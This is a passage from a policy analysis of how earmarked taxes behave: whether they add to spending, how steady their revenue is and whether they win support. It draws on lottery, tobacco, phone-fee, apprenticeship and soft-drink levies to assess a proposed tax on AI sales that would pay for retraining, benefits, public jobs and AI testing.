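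They also found that political power was a poor predictor of how much highway money a state received, which makes estimates based on it unreliable. The formulas that divide most of the money predicted it much better. These formulas change rarely and use facts such as the length of a state's roads three years earlier, so they have little to do with what voters want this year. Estimates based on the formulas showed that a grant dollar added about $1.17 to spending in the same year. A further analysis put the effect over six years at about $1.30. States with large savings spent more of the money, perhaps because they had less need to use it elsewhere.

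Leduc and Wilson's work is stronger than Knight's, so highway grants probably add to spending at least dollar for dollar. But states have to spend the grants on eligible roads and contribute some of their own money to get them. The result is more relevant to grants Congress might give states and cities from an AI levy than to money it would give federal agencies.

### Tobacco settlement money

The best comparison for AI safety is a purpose that had almost no public funding before a large new source of revenue appeared. In 1998, the tobacco industry agreed in a joint settlement with 46 US states to pay them roughly $7 billion a year indefinitely. No law reserved the money, so each state could spend its share on anything.

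*Special Interest Groups and the Allocation of Public Funds* (Singhal, 2006) compared states' spending on programmes to reduce smoking before and after the settlement payments began. The median state went from spending nothing to $2.30 a person. An extra dollar of settlement money raised this spending by 20 cents, while an extra dollar of other income in the state had no effect. Spending jumped when the money arrived but hadn't risen earlier, while the lawsuits were drawing attention to the dangers of smoking, which suggests that the settlement money caused the increase.

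Singhal attributes this to politicians rewarding the health groups that helped win the money. These groups had supplied expert witnesses and campaigned against the industry, and a state that ignored them might get less help next time. Consistent with this, states that had filed their own lawsuits raised spending by an average of $3.45 a person, against $1.41 in states that only signed the final settlement. The governor's party also mattered, with states under Democratic governors spending 37 cents of an extra settlement dollar on reducing smoking and states under Republican governors spending 5 cents.

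The states spent about 80 cents of every dollar on things other than anti-smoking campaigns. Some of that was sensible, because they received more than they could usefully have spent on the campaigns. A law reserving part of the money might have kept more of it for them.

Sanders's fund would work in a similar way, because Congress could spend the proceeds on a very broad range of things. Singhal's results suggest that organised groups that had campaigned for the fund would get some of the money. That would help unions and perhaps safety researchers, but it would do less for people who haven't lost their jobs yet and so have no lobby.

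### Emergency-call fees

Americans pay a small monthly fee on their phone bills for the centres that answer 911 calls. Since 2008, Congress has required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, to report every year on states that spend the money on other things. For 2017, the FCC counted about $2.9 billion in fees and found that six states had diverted about $285 million, or just under 10% of the total.

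More than 90% of the money reached the purpose that customers were paying for, but the FCC checks where the fees went, not whether total spending rose. If a state spends all its fees on call centres and withdraws an equal amount of its own money, the FCC counts nothing as diverted. The share of fees that didn't add to spending could therefore be much higher than 10%.

Publicity hasn't stopped even open diversion. New York has appeared in the reports year after year, and it will soon bill AI developers for its new oversight office. The risk is smaller than with phone fees because that office had no earlier budget to cut. Still, the legislature should require the office to publish what it collects and spends.

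### Britain's Apprenticeship Levy

With Britain's Apprenticeship Levy, it was mainly companies that could replace old spending with levy money. Since April 2017, employers with a yearly pay bill above £3 million have paid 0.5% of it, minus a £15,000 allowance. A company with a £10 million pay bill pays £35,000 a year. In England, the company can spend this money on approved apprenticeship training, but it loses whatever it doesn't use in time.

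A company that already spent £35,000 a year on courses for its managers could switch to similar courses that counted as apprenticeships. It would recover its whole levy, and its managers would get about as much training as before.

The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, reported in 2019 that some employers were replacing their graduate and management schemes with apprenticeships. It warned that the government might be paying for training that would have happened anyway. A year later the think tank EDSK estimated that £1.2 billion, about half of the levy money spent up to then, had gone on courses that weren't genuine apprenticeships. That figure depends on EDSK's own definition of an apprenticeship, and some of the people on those courses would probably not have been trained otherwise.

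The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from about 495,000 in 2016–17 to about 376,000 in 2017–18. The apprenticeship levy can't explain the whole fall, because the government was also tightening its training standards. But reserving a tax for apprenticeships didn't guarantee that more people would start them.

An AI levy would have the same weakness if it paid employers for things they already do. Warner's fund would help keep workers in their jobs, but some employers would claim the money for workers they had no plans to dismiss. Kelly's bill would pay for work placements, including some for people the employer would have hired anyway. Letting developers deduct their own safety research from a levy would encourage them to relabel other work as safety research, as a tax credit would.

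### What this means for each AI purpose

The table applies the simple model to the levies discussed earlier, using $150 billion of AI revenue and assuming that sales don't fall. The last column shows how much each levy would still add to spending if the government withdrew as much of its existing money as it could.

| Purpose | Levy money | Existing public money | Minimum additional spending |
|---|---|---|---|
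| Training, with 20% of a 3% levy | $900 million | $3.2 billion | Nothing |
| Unemployment benefits, with all of a 10% levy | $15 billion | $34.4 billion | Nothing |
| Public jobs, with 80% of a 3% levy | $3.6 billion | Little at federal level | Nearly $3.6 billion in federal spending |
| A testing institute with Britain's budget, with a 0.1% levy | $150 million | $86 million | $64 million |
| New York's oversight office, at an assumed cost of $10 million | $10 million | None | $10 million |

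**Training** is the purpose for which levy money is most at risk of replacing existing funding. If the levy had the same effect as lottery money for schools, $900 million would add between $450 million and $630 million to spending. If each dollar added only 19 cents, as Dye and McGuire found for highways, it would add $171 million. The lower end seems more likely, because future trainees have nobody to defend their funding the way parents and teachers defend school budgets.

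**Unemployment benefits** work differently, because the law entitles each person to a certain amount. A levy gives the unemployed more only if it pays for a higher benefit, such as the extra $258 a week that would raise the average benefit to $750 under Kelly's bill. If it only helps to pay for existing benefits, it may still spare employers a tax increase.

However, a state could cut its own benefit by $50 and the worker would still get $750, because the fund would have to pay $308. The state could then lower its payroll taxes and let AI companies cover the difference. Congress could prevent this by basing the top-up on what each state paid before the bill passed.

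**Public jobs** would be almost entirely new as a federal programme, but Casar would give the money to states, cities and other groups that already employ people. A city might use a grant for 100 child-care jobs to pay for 40 jobs that it would have funded itself. If each job cost $60,000, the $6 million grant would add only 60 jobs, at $100,000 each. Cities with tight budgets would be especially tempted to do this, and there would be many of them during mass unemployment.

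**Testing and oversight** are the safest uses. They need little money and have small budgets now, so a government has little to take away. This protection weakens once a country has built a substantial institute. In Britain, in the worst case, 57% of a 0.1% levy would replace existing government spending.

Public funding for **safety research** works similarly, but developers pay for much of the research themselves. If a levy paid universities to study something developers were already studying, the developers might do less of it. This is another reason to spend the money on work that companies have little incentive to fund.

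### Rules against cutting existing budgets

A maintenance-of-effort rule forbids a government from cutting its existing spending on a purpose when earmarked money arrives. In the hypothetical retraining example, the government would have to keep spending its own $10 billion, so the $3 billion levy would bring the total to $13 billion.

This rule works well in the first year but gradually stops working. Retraining costs rise over time, and without the levy the government might have raised its budget by 4% a year, to about $12.2 billion after five years. If the rule requires only $10 billion, the government can keep its own contribution there and let the levy cover the growth. The total is still $13 billion, but only $0.8 billion of it is additional. By the seventh year the levy adds nothing to spending, even though the government has followed the rule.

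Education Week (1987) reported on a study that called requirements meant to make state lottery money add to school spending "usually ineffective" because inflation pushes spending up every year anyway. Nobody could tell whether schools were getting more than they would have without the lottery.

Governments can also evade these rules more deliberately:

- They can cut the budget in the year before the rule takes effect, so that it protects a smaller amount.
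- They can count other spending towards the requirement. US states have done this with welfare, counting preschool programmes and even money spent by charities.
- They can ask for an exemption in a recession, when people who have lost their jobs most need the money.

A better rule would base the required amount on an average of several earlier years, raise it each year in line with wages and list exactly which programmes count. The condition on the FDA's drug-review fees also carries a penalty, because the agency can't collect the fees if Congress breaks the condition.

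Copying that penalty for an AI levy could backfire. Drug companies wanted the fees to continue because they paid for faster reviews, but AI companies might welcome the end of a levy. If a $300 million levy depended on Congress giving a testing body at least $20 million of ordinary money, the companies could escape the whole levy by persuading Congress to give $19 million instead. A safer rule would keep the levy in place and require Congress to restore the missing money before spending any of the proceeds on other things.

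A federal rule can bind states and cities that accept grants, but a later Congress can change the law if it wants to cut its own spending. Strong rules are therefore most useful for programmes like Casar's, which would send money to other governments. His conditions for the jobs in his programme wouldn't on their own stop a city from moving existing employees onto a federal grant. The main terms of Kelly's, Salinas's and Sanders's bills don't include a maintenance-of-effort rule either.

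Congress could also copy Georgia and reserve the money for new programmes. Checking whether a child-care centre existed last year is much easier than estimating what a city would have spent on child care without a grant. Some cities would close an old centre and reopen it under a new name, so the law should require inspectors to count jobs across the city's whole child-care service.

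## How steady the revenue would be

A programme that hires 60,000 people this year needs about as much money next year to keep them all. A rule against cutting its ordinary budget doesn't help if the levy brings in less. AI companies' sales have grown very quickly so far, but that is weak evidence of what would happen to sales in a recession or a price war.

### Volatility, decline and bad timing

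Volatility is how widely a tax's yearly growth varies around its average. Economists usually measure it with the standard deviation. Suppose two levies each raise $1 billion and then grow by an average of 10% a year for three years. One grows by exactly 10% every year, so it has no volatility, and it ends at $1.33 billion. The other grows by 40%, shrinks by 20% and then grows by 10%. Its standard deviation is 30 percentage points, and it ends at only $1.23 billion because of the ups and downs.

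A tax base can also shrink permanently, as cigarette sales have. Savings can carry a programme through a bad year, but they only delay cuts if revenue never recovers.

Revenue from a levy can grow over the years and still fall when people most need help. This matters much more for unemployment benefits than for safety research, because a recession increases the need for benefits but not for research.

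### Price and use

The revenue from a percentage tax on AI depends on three numbers:

revenue = tax rate × price × quantity

The table applies this to a 3% tax on $100 billion of sales. In both later cases the price halves, but use grows by different amounts.

| | At the start | Use quadruples | Use rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a million tokens | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Tokens sold | 10 quadrillion | 40 quadrillion | 15 quadrillion |
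| Sales | $100 billion | $200 billion | $75 billion |
| Revenue at 3% | $3 billion | $6 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Rate that would raise $3 billion | 3% | 1.5% | 4% |

Revenue doubles in one case and falls by a quarter in the other, although customers use more AI in both. In general, if the price falls by a fraction *d*, use has to grow by *d*/(1 − *d*) to keep revenue constant. A 50% price cut requires twice as much use, and a 90% cut requires ten times as much.

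Exponential View estimates that customers use 12% to 18% more AI when prices fall by 10%. Revenue from a percentage tax on AI spending would then rise by between 0.8% and 6.2%, but it would fall if usage grew slightly less than the low estimate. If the same pattern held until prices had halved, revenue would rise by between 5% and 49%. A fixed charge per token wouldn't lose revenue as prices fell, but it would take a growing share of the price.

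### Britain's soft drinks levy

Britain's levy on sugary drinks shows how far off a revenue forecast can be when companies change what they sell. The government announced the levy in 2016, two years before it began, and expected it to raise £520 million in its first year. Manufacturers used the time to cut the sugar in their drinks below the taxable level of 5 grams per 100 millilitres. By the time the levy started, the government expected only £240 million.

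The soft drinks levy achieved its main aim. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2026) estimates that it cut calories by an average of 18 a person per day. The government had promised to spend the revenue on children's health and school sports, but in 2017 it cut a planned fund for school facilities from £415 million to £100 million, partly because it expected less revenue. It still doubled the yearly grant for sports in primary schools.

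The amounts companies owed under the levy have been fairly steady since then, according to the *Soft Drinks Industry Levy statistics commentary 2026* (2026) from HMRC, Britain's tax authority.

| Financial year | Amount owed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | £345 million | |
| 2022–23 | £365 million | +5.7% |
| 2023–24 | £331 million | −9.3% |
| 2024–25 | £323 million | −2.4% |

The standard deviation of those three changes is about 7.5 percentage points. The slow decline is more worrying. The charge per litre stayed the same from 2018 to March 2025 while prices in general rose by more than a quarter, so the money bought less each year even when the total did not fall.

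In April 2025 the UK government raised the Soft Drinks Industry Levy by about 8%. Companies owed 10.4% more over the next six months than in the same months of 2024, so the quantity of taxed sugary drinks must have grown by a little over 2%. The levy rose again in April 2026, to 27.8p a litre for the most sugary drinks, according to *Check if your drink is liable for the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*.

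The government is also extending the levy to more drinks. A draft clause in *Soft drinks industry levy* (2026) would lower the sugar level at which the levy applies to 4.5 grams, and HMRC and HM Treasury plan to end the exemption for sweetened milk drinks in January 2028. The Institute for Fiscal Studies expects these changes to affect a smaller share of the market than the original levy did.

An AI levy could have the same problem before it collected anything. Casar's bill would give companies a year's notice, which is enough time to rewrite contracts and change product bundles. Any forecast based on sales before the law would not account for those changes.

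### Tobacco taxes that pay for children's programmes

Since 1999, California has funded services for children under six with a 50-cent tax on each pack of cigarettes. The tax raised more than $600 million in its first full year. Two decades later it raised only about half as much because people smoked less, although the number of young children in the state had not fallen by half.

Rising costs make a decline like this worse. If cigarette sales fall by 4% a year and the cost of running a nursery rises by 3% a year, a fixed tax per pack pays for about a quarter as much after 20 years.

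Some smokers also switch to untaxed cigarettes. Tax Foundation's *Excise Taxes* estimates that smuggling cost the states more than $4.6 billion in 2024, including nearly $1.4 billion in California. In 2016 California's voters added another $2 to the tax, and the law set aside some of the new money to replace what older programmes would lose when the higher price reduced smoking. It does not replace what those programmes lose from the long decline in smoking.

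Congress avoided the problem when it expanded health insurance for children in 2009. It raised the federal cigarette tax to about $1.01 a pack to cover the cost, but put the revenue in the general fund and approved the programme's money separately. Federal tobacco revenue has since fallen by more than a third, but the programme hasn't had to shrink with it because other taxpayers have covered the difference.

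Many federal taxes on particular products have a similar problem. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Excise Tax Revenues* (2026) puts their total at $106 billion in 2025, about 2% of federal revenue, and projects that they will shrink relative to the economy through 2036. AI sales are growing much faster than the economy, so an AI levy wouldn't have this problem at first. It could later if the tax led businesses to use less AI, which is one of Casar's aims.

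### The Universal Service Fund

The Universal Service Fund, Casar's precedent for an adjustable rate, helps pay for phone and internet service for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries. The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) shows how the rate follows from the programmes' costs:

1. The programmes need $2.003 billion for the quarter.
2. Phone companies expect $7.222 billion in revenue from interstate and international service.
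3. That revenue includes the fees companies pass on to their customers, so the FCC subtracts the $2.003 billion. It then takes off 1% for unpaid bills, which leaves $5.167 billion.
4. Dividing $2.003 billion by $5.167 billion gives a rate of 38.8%.

A customer with $10 of interstate charges could therefore pay another $3.88.

This was the highest rate in the fund's history, according to Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reported earlier that the rate was below 6% in 2000 and stayed under 20% until the end of 2018. The rate has risen mainly because taxable revenue has fallen by more than 47% since late 2015 (Broadband Breakfast, *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026*, 2025). With costs constant at $2 billion a quarter, a fall of that size would raise the rate from about 17% to nearly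 39%.

The federal Universal Service Fund draws on telecom revenue that is still falling. *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2026), from USAC, the nonprofit company that runs the fund, put that revenue at $6.91 billion for the fourth quarter, 4% less than the quarter before. If the fund's costs had stayed the same, the rate charged on that revenue would have had to rise to about 41%.

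The arrangement has funded the programmes throughout, so in that sense it works. But the fund now mainly supports broadband, while the charge still falls on voice service, which people buy less of. Customers who still pay for long-distance calls are therefore subsidising broadband, which replaced those calls.

Ramzanali's list of possible AI taxes includes extending Universal Service Fund contributions to data centres, which would give the fund a growing base. An AI levy could also need a new base one day. If AI companies stop selling tokens and start selling finished legal work or software, a law written around tokens would have the wrong base unless it also taxed revenue, as Casar's does.

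### Which taxes swing the most

US states have long dealt with volatile taxes. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research organisation, measures a tax's volatility as the standard deviation of its yearly revenue growth, after removing the effects of changes in tax law. Taxes on oil and minerals are among the most volatile, because price and production can fall together. Alaska, which relies heavily on oil, has had some of the least predictable revenue in the country.

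Broad taxes tend to be steadier, but no common tax is always the steadiest. *Tax Base Elasticities* (Bruce, Fox and Tuttle, 2006) compared how states' income and sales tax bases respond to changes in personal income. Over the long run, the income tax base responded more than twice as strongly as the sales tax base. Over shorter periods, the income tax was more volatile in some states and the sales tax in others. A fast-growing tax base is therefore not necessarily volatile, and growth can make up for some volatility if the state saves in good years.

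An AI levy looks more like an oil tax than a sales tax, since it depends on one industry and on prices that can change quickly. Unlike oil companies, which sell a product with a world price, AI companies can still raise their prices by releasing better models.

Chen and Lee (2009), in *General Fund Financing, Earmarking, Economic Stabilization, and Welfare*, argued that earmarking makes the economy as a whole steadier. In their two-industry model, the economy follows a single stable path when taxes on each industry pay for public services to that same industry. If one industry's taxes help pay for services to the other, investors' optimism or pessimism can become self-fulfilling, and the economy may swing between fast and slow growth with no outside cause.

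This result gives little support to Casar or Kelly. Taxing AI companies to pay for child care or unemployment benefits moves money from one industry to others, which is the unstable arrangement in the model. New York's charge is closer to the stable one because it pays for supervising the companies that owe it. The model has no reserves or bad years for revenue, so it can't show whether a particular fund would run short.

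### How steady are AI sales?

Companies' capacity to supply AI is still growing fast, though more slowly than before. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. In November it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 and expected that pace to slow.

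If use grew as fast as that capacity, prices could fall by up to 78% in a year before a percentage tax lost revenue. If use grew 2.5-fold, prices could fall by only 60%. But use could grow more slowly than capacity if companies built data centres and found too few customers for them. Prices would then probably fall while many of the chips sat idle.

The revenue would also depend on very few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together have sales of about $150 billion a year, a little over half of which is Anthropic's. If Anthropic's sales fell by 40% and OpenAI's didn't change, the levy would lose about 22% of its revenue. By comparison, 3,191 companies filed complete revenue reports with the Universal Service Fund for the fourth quarter of 2026.

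A simple formula shows why the number of payers matters. If each company's sales have a standard deviation of *s*, and the companies' fortunes are unrelated, the total has a standard deviation of:

*s* × √(sum of each company's share squared)

If *s* is 30 percentage points, the total is about 21 points for two companies with shares of 54% and 46%. It would be less than one point for a thousand companies with equal shares.

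In practice, AI companies' fortunes are linked, which can make revenue more or less steady. If one company loses customers to another that also pays the levy, the government loses nothing. If businesses everywhere cut their AI budgets, revenue would fall even with a thousand companies paying. The worst case is that customers move to models the levy doesn't cover, such as ones they download and run themselves. The leading AI companies also still rely on investors to cover their losses, so if investors lost confidence, these companies could have to raise prices or close products even if demand were strong.

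Seattle's payroll tax on large employers similarly depends on a few technology companies. Kelly's additional tax on digital advertising would spread the risk more widely, because advertising sales are large and long established. However, businesses cut advertising in recessions too.

### Casar's tax in two downturns

Casar told The New York Times in *The A.I. Token Tax* that his levy would tax "something that would grow as unemployment grows". AI sales may rise as companies replace workers, and his bill would also raise the tax rate once U-4 unemployment passes 5%.

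The table compares unemployment caused by AI with an ordinary recession in which businesses cut their AI spending by 40%. For illustration, the 3% rate rises by one percentage point for each extra point of unemployment. Public jobs get 80% of the money and cost $60,000 each, as before.

| | At the start | AI replaces workers | Ordinary recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-4 unemployment | 5% | 10% | 10% |
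| AI revenue | $150 billion | $300 billion | $90 billion |
| Revenue from a fixed 3% tax | $4.5 billion | $9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Rate that rises with unemployment | 3% | 8% | 8% |
| Revenue from the rising rate | $4.5 billion | $24 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Public jobs | 60,000 | 320,000 | 96,000 |

Casar's claim holds when AI causes the unemployment. In the ordinary recession, AI sales fall as unemployment rises, so the programme shrinks unless the tax rate rises enough to make up the loss. With sales at $90 billion, the rate has to reach at least 5% to raise the original $4.5 billion. If it rose by only a quarter of a point for each point that unemployment rose, it would reach 4.25% and raise $3.8 billion.

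Neither amount comes close to meeting the need. Five extra percentage points of unemployment means about 8.5 million more people out of work, and the programme would have jobs for fewer than one in 25 of them in the AI scenario and about one in 90 in the recession.

The higher rate also has drawbacks. In an ordinary recession, it would more than double the tax on companies that hadn't caused the layoffs and whose sales had just fallen. And if the Treasury used its emergency power to suspend the tax during a severe slump, the jobs programme would lose its income when people most needed the jobs.

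In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) extended an economic model of automation and found that any fixed AI tax does serious damage if legislators are wrong about whether AI mostly replaces workers or mostly makes them more productive. They propose instead a tax on AI use that rises when real wages fall and becomes a subsidy when real wages rise. An independent body would adjust the rate based on either wages or unemployment caused by AI. Of the policies they compared, only this one improved welfare in both cases.

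That avoids punishing AI companies for an ordinary recession, provided the body can tell which layoffs AI caused. Employers' own explanations are unreliable, and real wages can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Inflation lowered them in the United States in 2021 and 2022, and a wage trigger would have raised the tax as a result.

It would also be a poor way to fund a programme. In the ordinary recession above, the rate would stay at 3% if AI had caused none of the unemployment, so revenue would fall to $2.7 billion. In good times the government would pay AI users rather than tax them, so a fund that relied on the tax would have no income. Legislators who want the benefits of this rule should fund the jobs programme from another tax.

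### How large a reserve would have to be

Suppose a levy normally raises $4.5 billion a year and the programme spends all of it. If revenue then runs 40% below normal for two years, the programme is short by $1.8 billion each year and needs a reserve of $3.6 billion, or 80% of a normal year's revenue. Worse cases need more:

| What happens | Share of a normal year's revenue | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|
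| Revenue is 40% lower for two years | 80% | $3.6 billion |
| Revenue falls by 40%, then by another 40% | 104% | $4.7 billion |
| Revenue is 40% lower for two years and costs are 25% higher | 130% | $5.9 billion |

A programme can build a reserve quickly if it saves part of its revenue from the start. If revenue fell by 40% for two years, a programme that spends 80% of its normal revenue would be short by 20% of a normal year's revenue each year. It would need a reserve of 40%, which it could save in two years. A programme that spends 90% would need 60%, which would take six years to save. Weinberg's lockbox would save from the start in this way.

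The reserve target has to grow with the programme. A reserve that covers two bad years when the levy raises $4.5 billion would cover only one if the programme doubled. A reserve also can't sustain spending indefinitely if revenue keeps falling. If revenue fell by 5% every year and spending didn't change, a reserve of 80% of a year's revenue would run out in the sixth year.

State unemployment insurance is the closest real example, because states are supposed to build up trust funds while most people have jobs. They tax each worker's pay only up to a limit, called the taxable wage base. Some states raise the limit automatically as wages grow, and others leave it unchanged for years. A $10,000 base covers a third of a $30,000 salary but only a sixth of a $60,000 one.

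*Back to the base-ics* (Raderman, 2026) found that states without automatic increases had used higher tax rates to compensate, but still raised less money relative to the size of their economies. Trust funds in states with automatic increases did better in recessions. An AI levy set as a percentage of sales would keep up with prices without adjustment. A levy with fixed amounts, such as Salinas's cent per kilowatt-hour, should increase automatically.

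### Borrowing against future revenue

A fund that runs short can borrow and repay the money when revenue recovers. After the 2008 financial crisis, more than 30 states borrowed from the federal government to keep paying unemployment benefits, and at one point they owed over $40 billion. Claimants got their money on time, but employers in states that were slow to repay had to pay higher federal payroll taxes, often while unemployment was still high.

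Borrowing against a levy is riskier when nobody can predict its revenue. Suppose a fund borrows $30 billion, the size of the start-up appropriation in Kelly's bill, at 4% interest. If the levy raises $4.5 billion a year and all of it goes to repayment, the fund repays the debt in about eight years. If revenue is 40% lower, repayment takes 15 years, because a much larger share of each payment goes to interest.

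The federal government can usually borrow cheaply in a recession, so it doesn't need a levy fund to borrow for extra unemployment benefits. It would be simpler for Congress to pay for them from general borrowing, which wouldn't make future displaced workers wait while the fund repays the cost of helping earlier ones.

### Investing the money

An endowment invests its money and spends a fixed share of its value each year. If the investments return 4% a year after inflation, the fund can spend 4% indefinitely without shrinking in real terms. At that rate, a testing institute with the same budget as Britain's, $86 million a year, would need an endowment of $2.15 billion, which a 3% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic could raise in less than six months. After that, the institute wouldn't depend on AI companies' sales.

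The levy would take many years to endow larger programs. Doubling the federal retraining budget would take an endowment of $80 billion, or nearly 18 years of the levy. Paying 26 weeks of benefits to a million people every year would take $320 billion, or 71 years. Workers who lost their jobs while the endowment was being built up would get nothing from it.

An endowment can still lose money in a bad year, but it can soften the effect by spending a share of its average value over the past five years. If its investments lose 30%, spending falls by 6% in the first year and, if they never recover, by the full 30% over five years. That gives an institute time to cut back without sudden layoffs.

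The fund should also invest outside the AI industry. Otherwise, a slump in the industry would reduce both the levy's revenue and the value of the fund's assets. Sanders's fund can't avoid this risk because it consists of AI shares.

A steady endowment doesn't guarantee steady payments to the public. Alaska's dividend dropped from its 2022 level to $1,312 in 2023, rose to $1,702 in 2024 and fell again in 2025, according to the text of Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill published by his office. The 2022 payment included one-off help with energy costs. Alaska withdraws money from its oil fund under a formula that averages the fund's value over five years, but state politicians decide each year how much of that money goes to dividends. To make payments reliable, a law would have to fix the amount each person received as well as the amount the fund paid out.

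### Setting the charge from the budget

The Universal Service Fund and New York's charge on developers base what companies owe on what the programme costs. This keeps the programme's income steady, and the companies bear the risk that sales will fall. How well this works depends on the size of the programme relative to the tax base.

The table shows the tax rate needed when AI sales are $150 billion and after they fall by 40%. It again assumes that each percentage point of tax reduces sales by 1.8%.

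| | Testing institute | Benefits for one million people |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $86 million | $12.8 billion |
| Rate on $150 billion of sales | 0.06% | 10.5% |
| Rate on $90 billion of sales | 0.10% | No rate raises enough |

The institute's charge would rise by two thirds, and hardly any customer would notice. With the tax that pays for the benefits, each increase in the rate would drive away more sales, until the government could no longer cover their cost. The limit is uncertain, because nobody has observed how customers respond to a tax that high. But the Universal Service Fund's rate has already reached 38.8%, for a programme that costs more than a quarter of the revenue it taxes.

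A charge like this also weakens the pressure on the agency to control costs, since it can bill companies more whenever it spends more. Congress could cap the rate and the budget, and require a vote to exceed either cap. A law letting an agency calculate the rate would be fairly secure in court, since in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Universal Service Fund against a claim that Congress had handed over too much of its taxing power.

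This kind of charge is best suited to funding oversight, because oversight's cost is small and fairly predictable. An endowment could fund long-term safety research, so that researchers would not have to worry about the industry's next bad year. Unemployment benefits need a reserve and, in a severe slump, money from the general fund, because no levy on a single industry could reliably cover them.

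## Whether earmarked taxes win votes and last

Even a levy with steady revenue is useful only if legislators pass it and their successors keep it. Supporters say earmarking helps with both, because voters accept a tax more readily when they know what it pays for, and later governments hesitate to take money from a protected purpose. There is good evidence that earmarks win support, but their record of lasting is much more mixed.

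### What carbon taxes show about public support

Researchers test how an earmark affects support by describing the same tax to different people and changing only the stated use of the money. They have done this most often with carbon taxes.

*Public support for carbon pricing policies and revenue recycling options* (Mohammadzadeh Valencia, Mohren and colleagues, 2024) combined 70 surveys of more than 100,000 people in 26 countries. Support was higher with every type of revenue use, but only spending on climate-friendly projects had a statistically significant effect. The comparison was with a tax whose revenue use was still undecided, according to MCC, the Berlin research institute that led the study. Payments to households in need were also well received, while many people were sceptical of equal payments to everyone.

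Unterguggenberger, Dreoni and Klenert (2026) reviewed 23 papers for the European Commission and were more positive about cash. They found that payments, tax cuts and green investment tended to make carbon pricing more acceptable. Nearly three quarters of the samples in those papers came from North America and Europe, including 31% from Germany alone.

Estimates of how much earmarking raises support for a tax vary widely. In a 2014 survey by Muhlenberg College and the University of Michigan, 34% of Americans supported a carbon tax when the question didn't say what it would pay for. Support rose to 56% if the government returned the money as a rebate and to 60% if it funded renewable energy research. But the same people answered the versions in turn, which may have encouraged them to notice the differences and react to them.

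A randomised experiment in Mexico found a much smaller effect. Flores-Macías (2016), in *Building Support for Taxation in Developing Countries*, asked people about paying more tax for public safety and varied the design of the tax. An earmark, oversight by citizens' groups and an expiry date each raised support by 5 to 7 percentage points. The effects were generally largest among people who distrusted the government. An effect of that size could decide a close vote but wouldn't be enough to pass an unpopular tax.

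Voters seem to want earmarks for two reasons, according to *Overcoming public resistance to carbon taxes*. They don't trust politicians to spend the money well, and they doubt that the tax will reduce pollution by itself. The second reason could also apply to AI. A 3% token tax would do little to stop a business from replacing an employee with AI, so a voter worried about jobs would care more about how the money was spent.

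### Why the purpose should match the tax

People prefer tax revenue to be spent on something related to what is taxed. In *Designing an acceptable and fair carbon tax*, Mus, Mercier and Chevallier (2023) ran six experiments with 7,100 people in Britain and France. They think people keep separate mental budgets and see carbon tax revenue as money for the environment, much as a family sees its holiday savings as money for the holiday. People showed the same preference for spending tobacco taxes on health and inheritance taxes on social programmes.

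In two of their experiments, with 706 and 429 people, Mus and colleagues used a ten-point scale to compare support for a carbon tax earmarked for the environment with support for one that had no earmark. Support also depended on how much of the money went to green projects. The most popular version spent most of the money on these projects and gave the rest to poorer households for sustainable purchases.

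In an experiment with 2,004 people in Spain, Maestre-Andrés, Drews and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon tax acceptability with information provision and mixed revenue uses*, also found that a carbon tax was most acceptable when the revenue funded climate projects. Participants considered the tax fairer and more effective too. Explaining how the revenue is used can make a tax more popular without changing the tax itself. In *How Malleable Are Pro-environmental Preferences?*, an experiment in Luxembourg, telling people where carbon tax revenue went had a large positive effect on their attitudes, while telling them that congestion charges usually become more popular once they start had almost no effect.

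By this reasoning, retraining displaced workers and testing AI models should be popular uses of an AI tax, more so than building highways, one of the purposes in Salinas's bill. But support for a tax usually falls as the rate rises. An experiment in Germany and the United States, reported by the science news site Inverse, found that a carbon tax of up to $50 to $70 a ton could win majority support if the revenue was used to benefit citizens, but only if other industrialised countries joined in. A 10% token tax might likewise need international agreement to win majority support, as well as to reduce the risk of losing customers to foreign sellers.

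### Health taxes and broken promises

Smith and Hellowell (2022), in *Managing the Politics of Earmarked Health Taxes*, found that public support for taxes on products such as tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks rose when there were credible promises to spend the money on health, in countries as different as Germany, Indonesia and New Zealand. Health ministries may like such promises, but finance ministries generally don't, because they lose the freedom to spend the money elsewhere.

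Governments sometimes don't spend earmarked taxes as promised. Voters in several US states approved tobacco taxes for particular purposes, and the states later diverted some of the money. In all 17 American studies in one review, tobacco companies fought earmarked tax increases, most often by arguing that the money would go to something other than its stated purpose. In some cases they then worked with medical groups that wanted the money for themselves, and so helped bring about the diversion they had warned of.

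AI companies could make the same argument against a jobs fund. Regular public accounts, preferably checked by an independent auditor, would be a good defence.

Spreading the money more widely can also build support inside a government. In French Polynesia, a tax on unhealthy food paid for programmes that benefited seven of the 17 ministers, and it had very broad ministerial backing. Salinas's five-way split makes more sense for the same reason, because a congressman who cares about highways may vote for a data-centre tax he would otherwise ignore, even if his voters don't see how the two are connected.

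### Do taxpayers watch an earmarked tax more closely?

People who know what their tax is for might complain when the government spends it on something else. Ahrenshop (2024), in *Tax Earmarking and Political Participation*, tested with 874 people in Ghana whether taxes for the general fund provoke more political activity than earmarked taxes. He suspected they would, because citizens get little information about how general funds are spent and expect politicians to have more freedom over them. If so, a weak government might earmark taxes to discourage political activity.

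Ahrenshop's online experiment randomly varied the proposed use of extra tax revenue and asked people whether they intended to take political action. Earmarking did not produce more pressure on the government than general taxation did. What people say they will do is a poor predictor of whether they will protest, but the result gives no reason to rely on taxpayers to stop the government from diverting the money. Ahrenshop also noted that earmarking is sometimes a condition of international loans, so governments don't always adopt it to please voters.

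### Polls on AI taxes in 2026

American polls on AI taxes mostly show majority support, but they ask very different questions and many of the sponsors favour such taxes.

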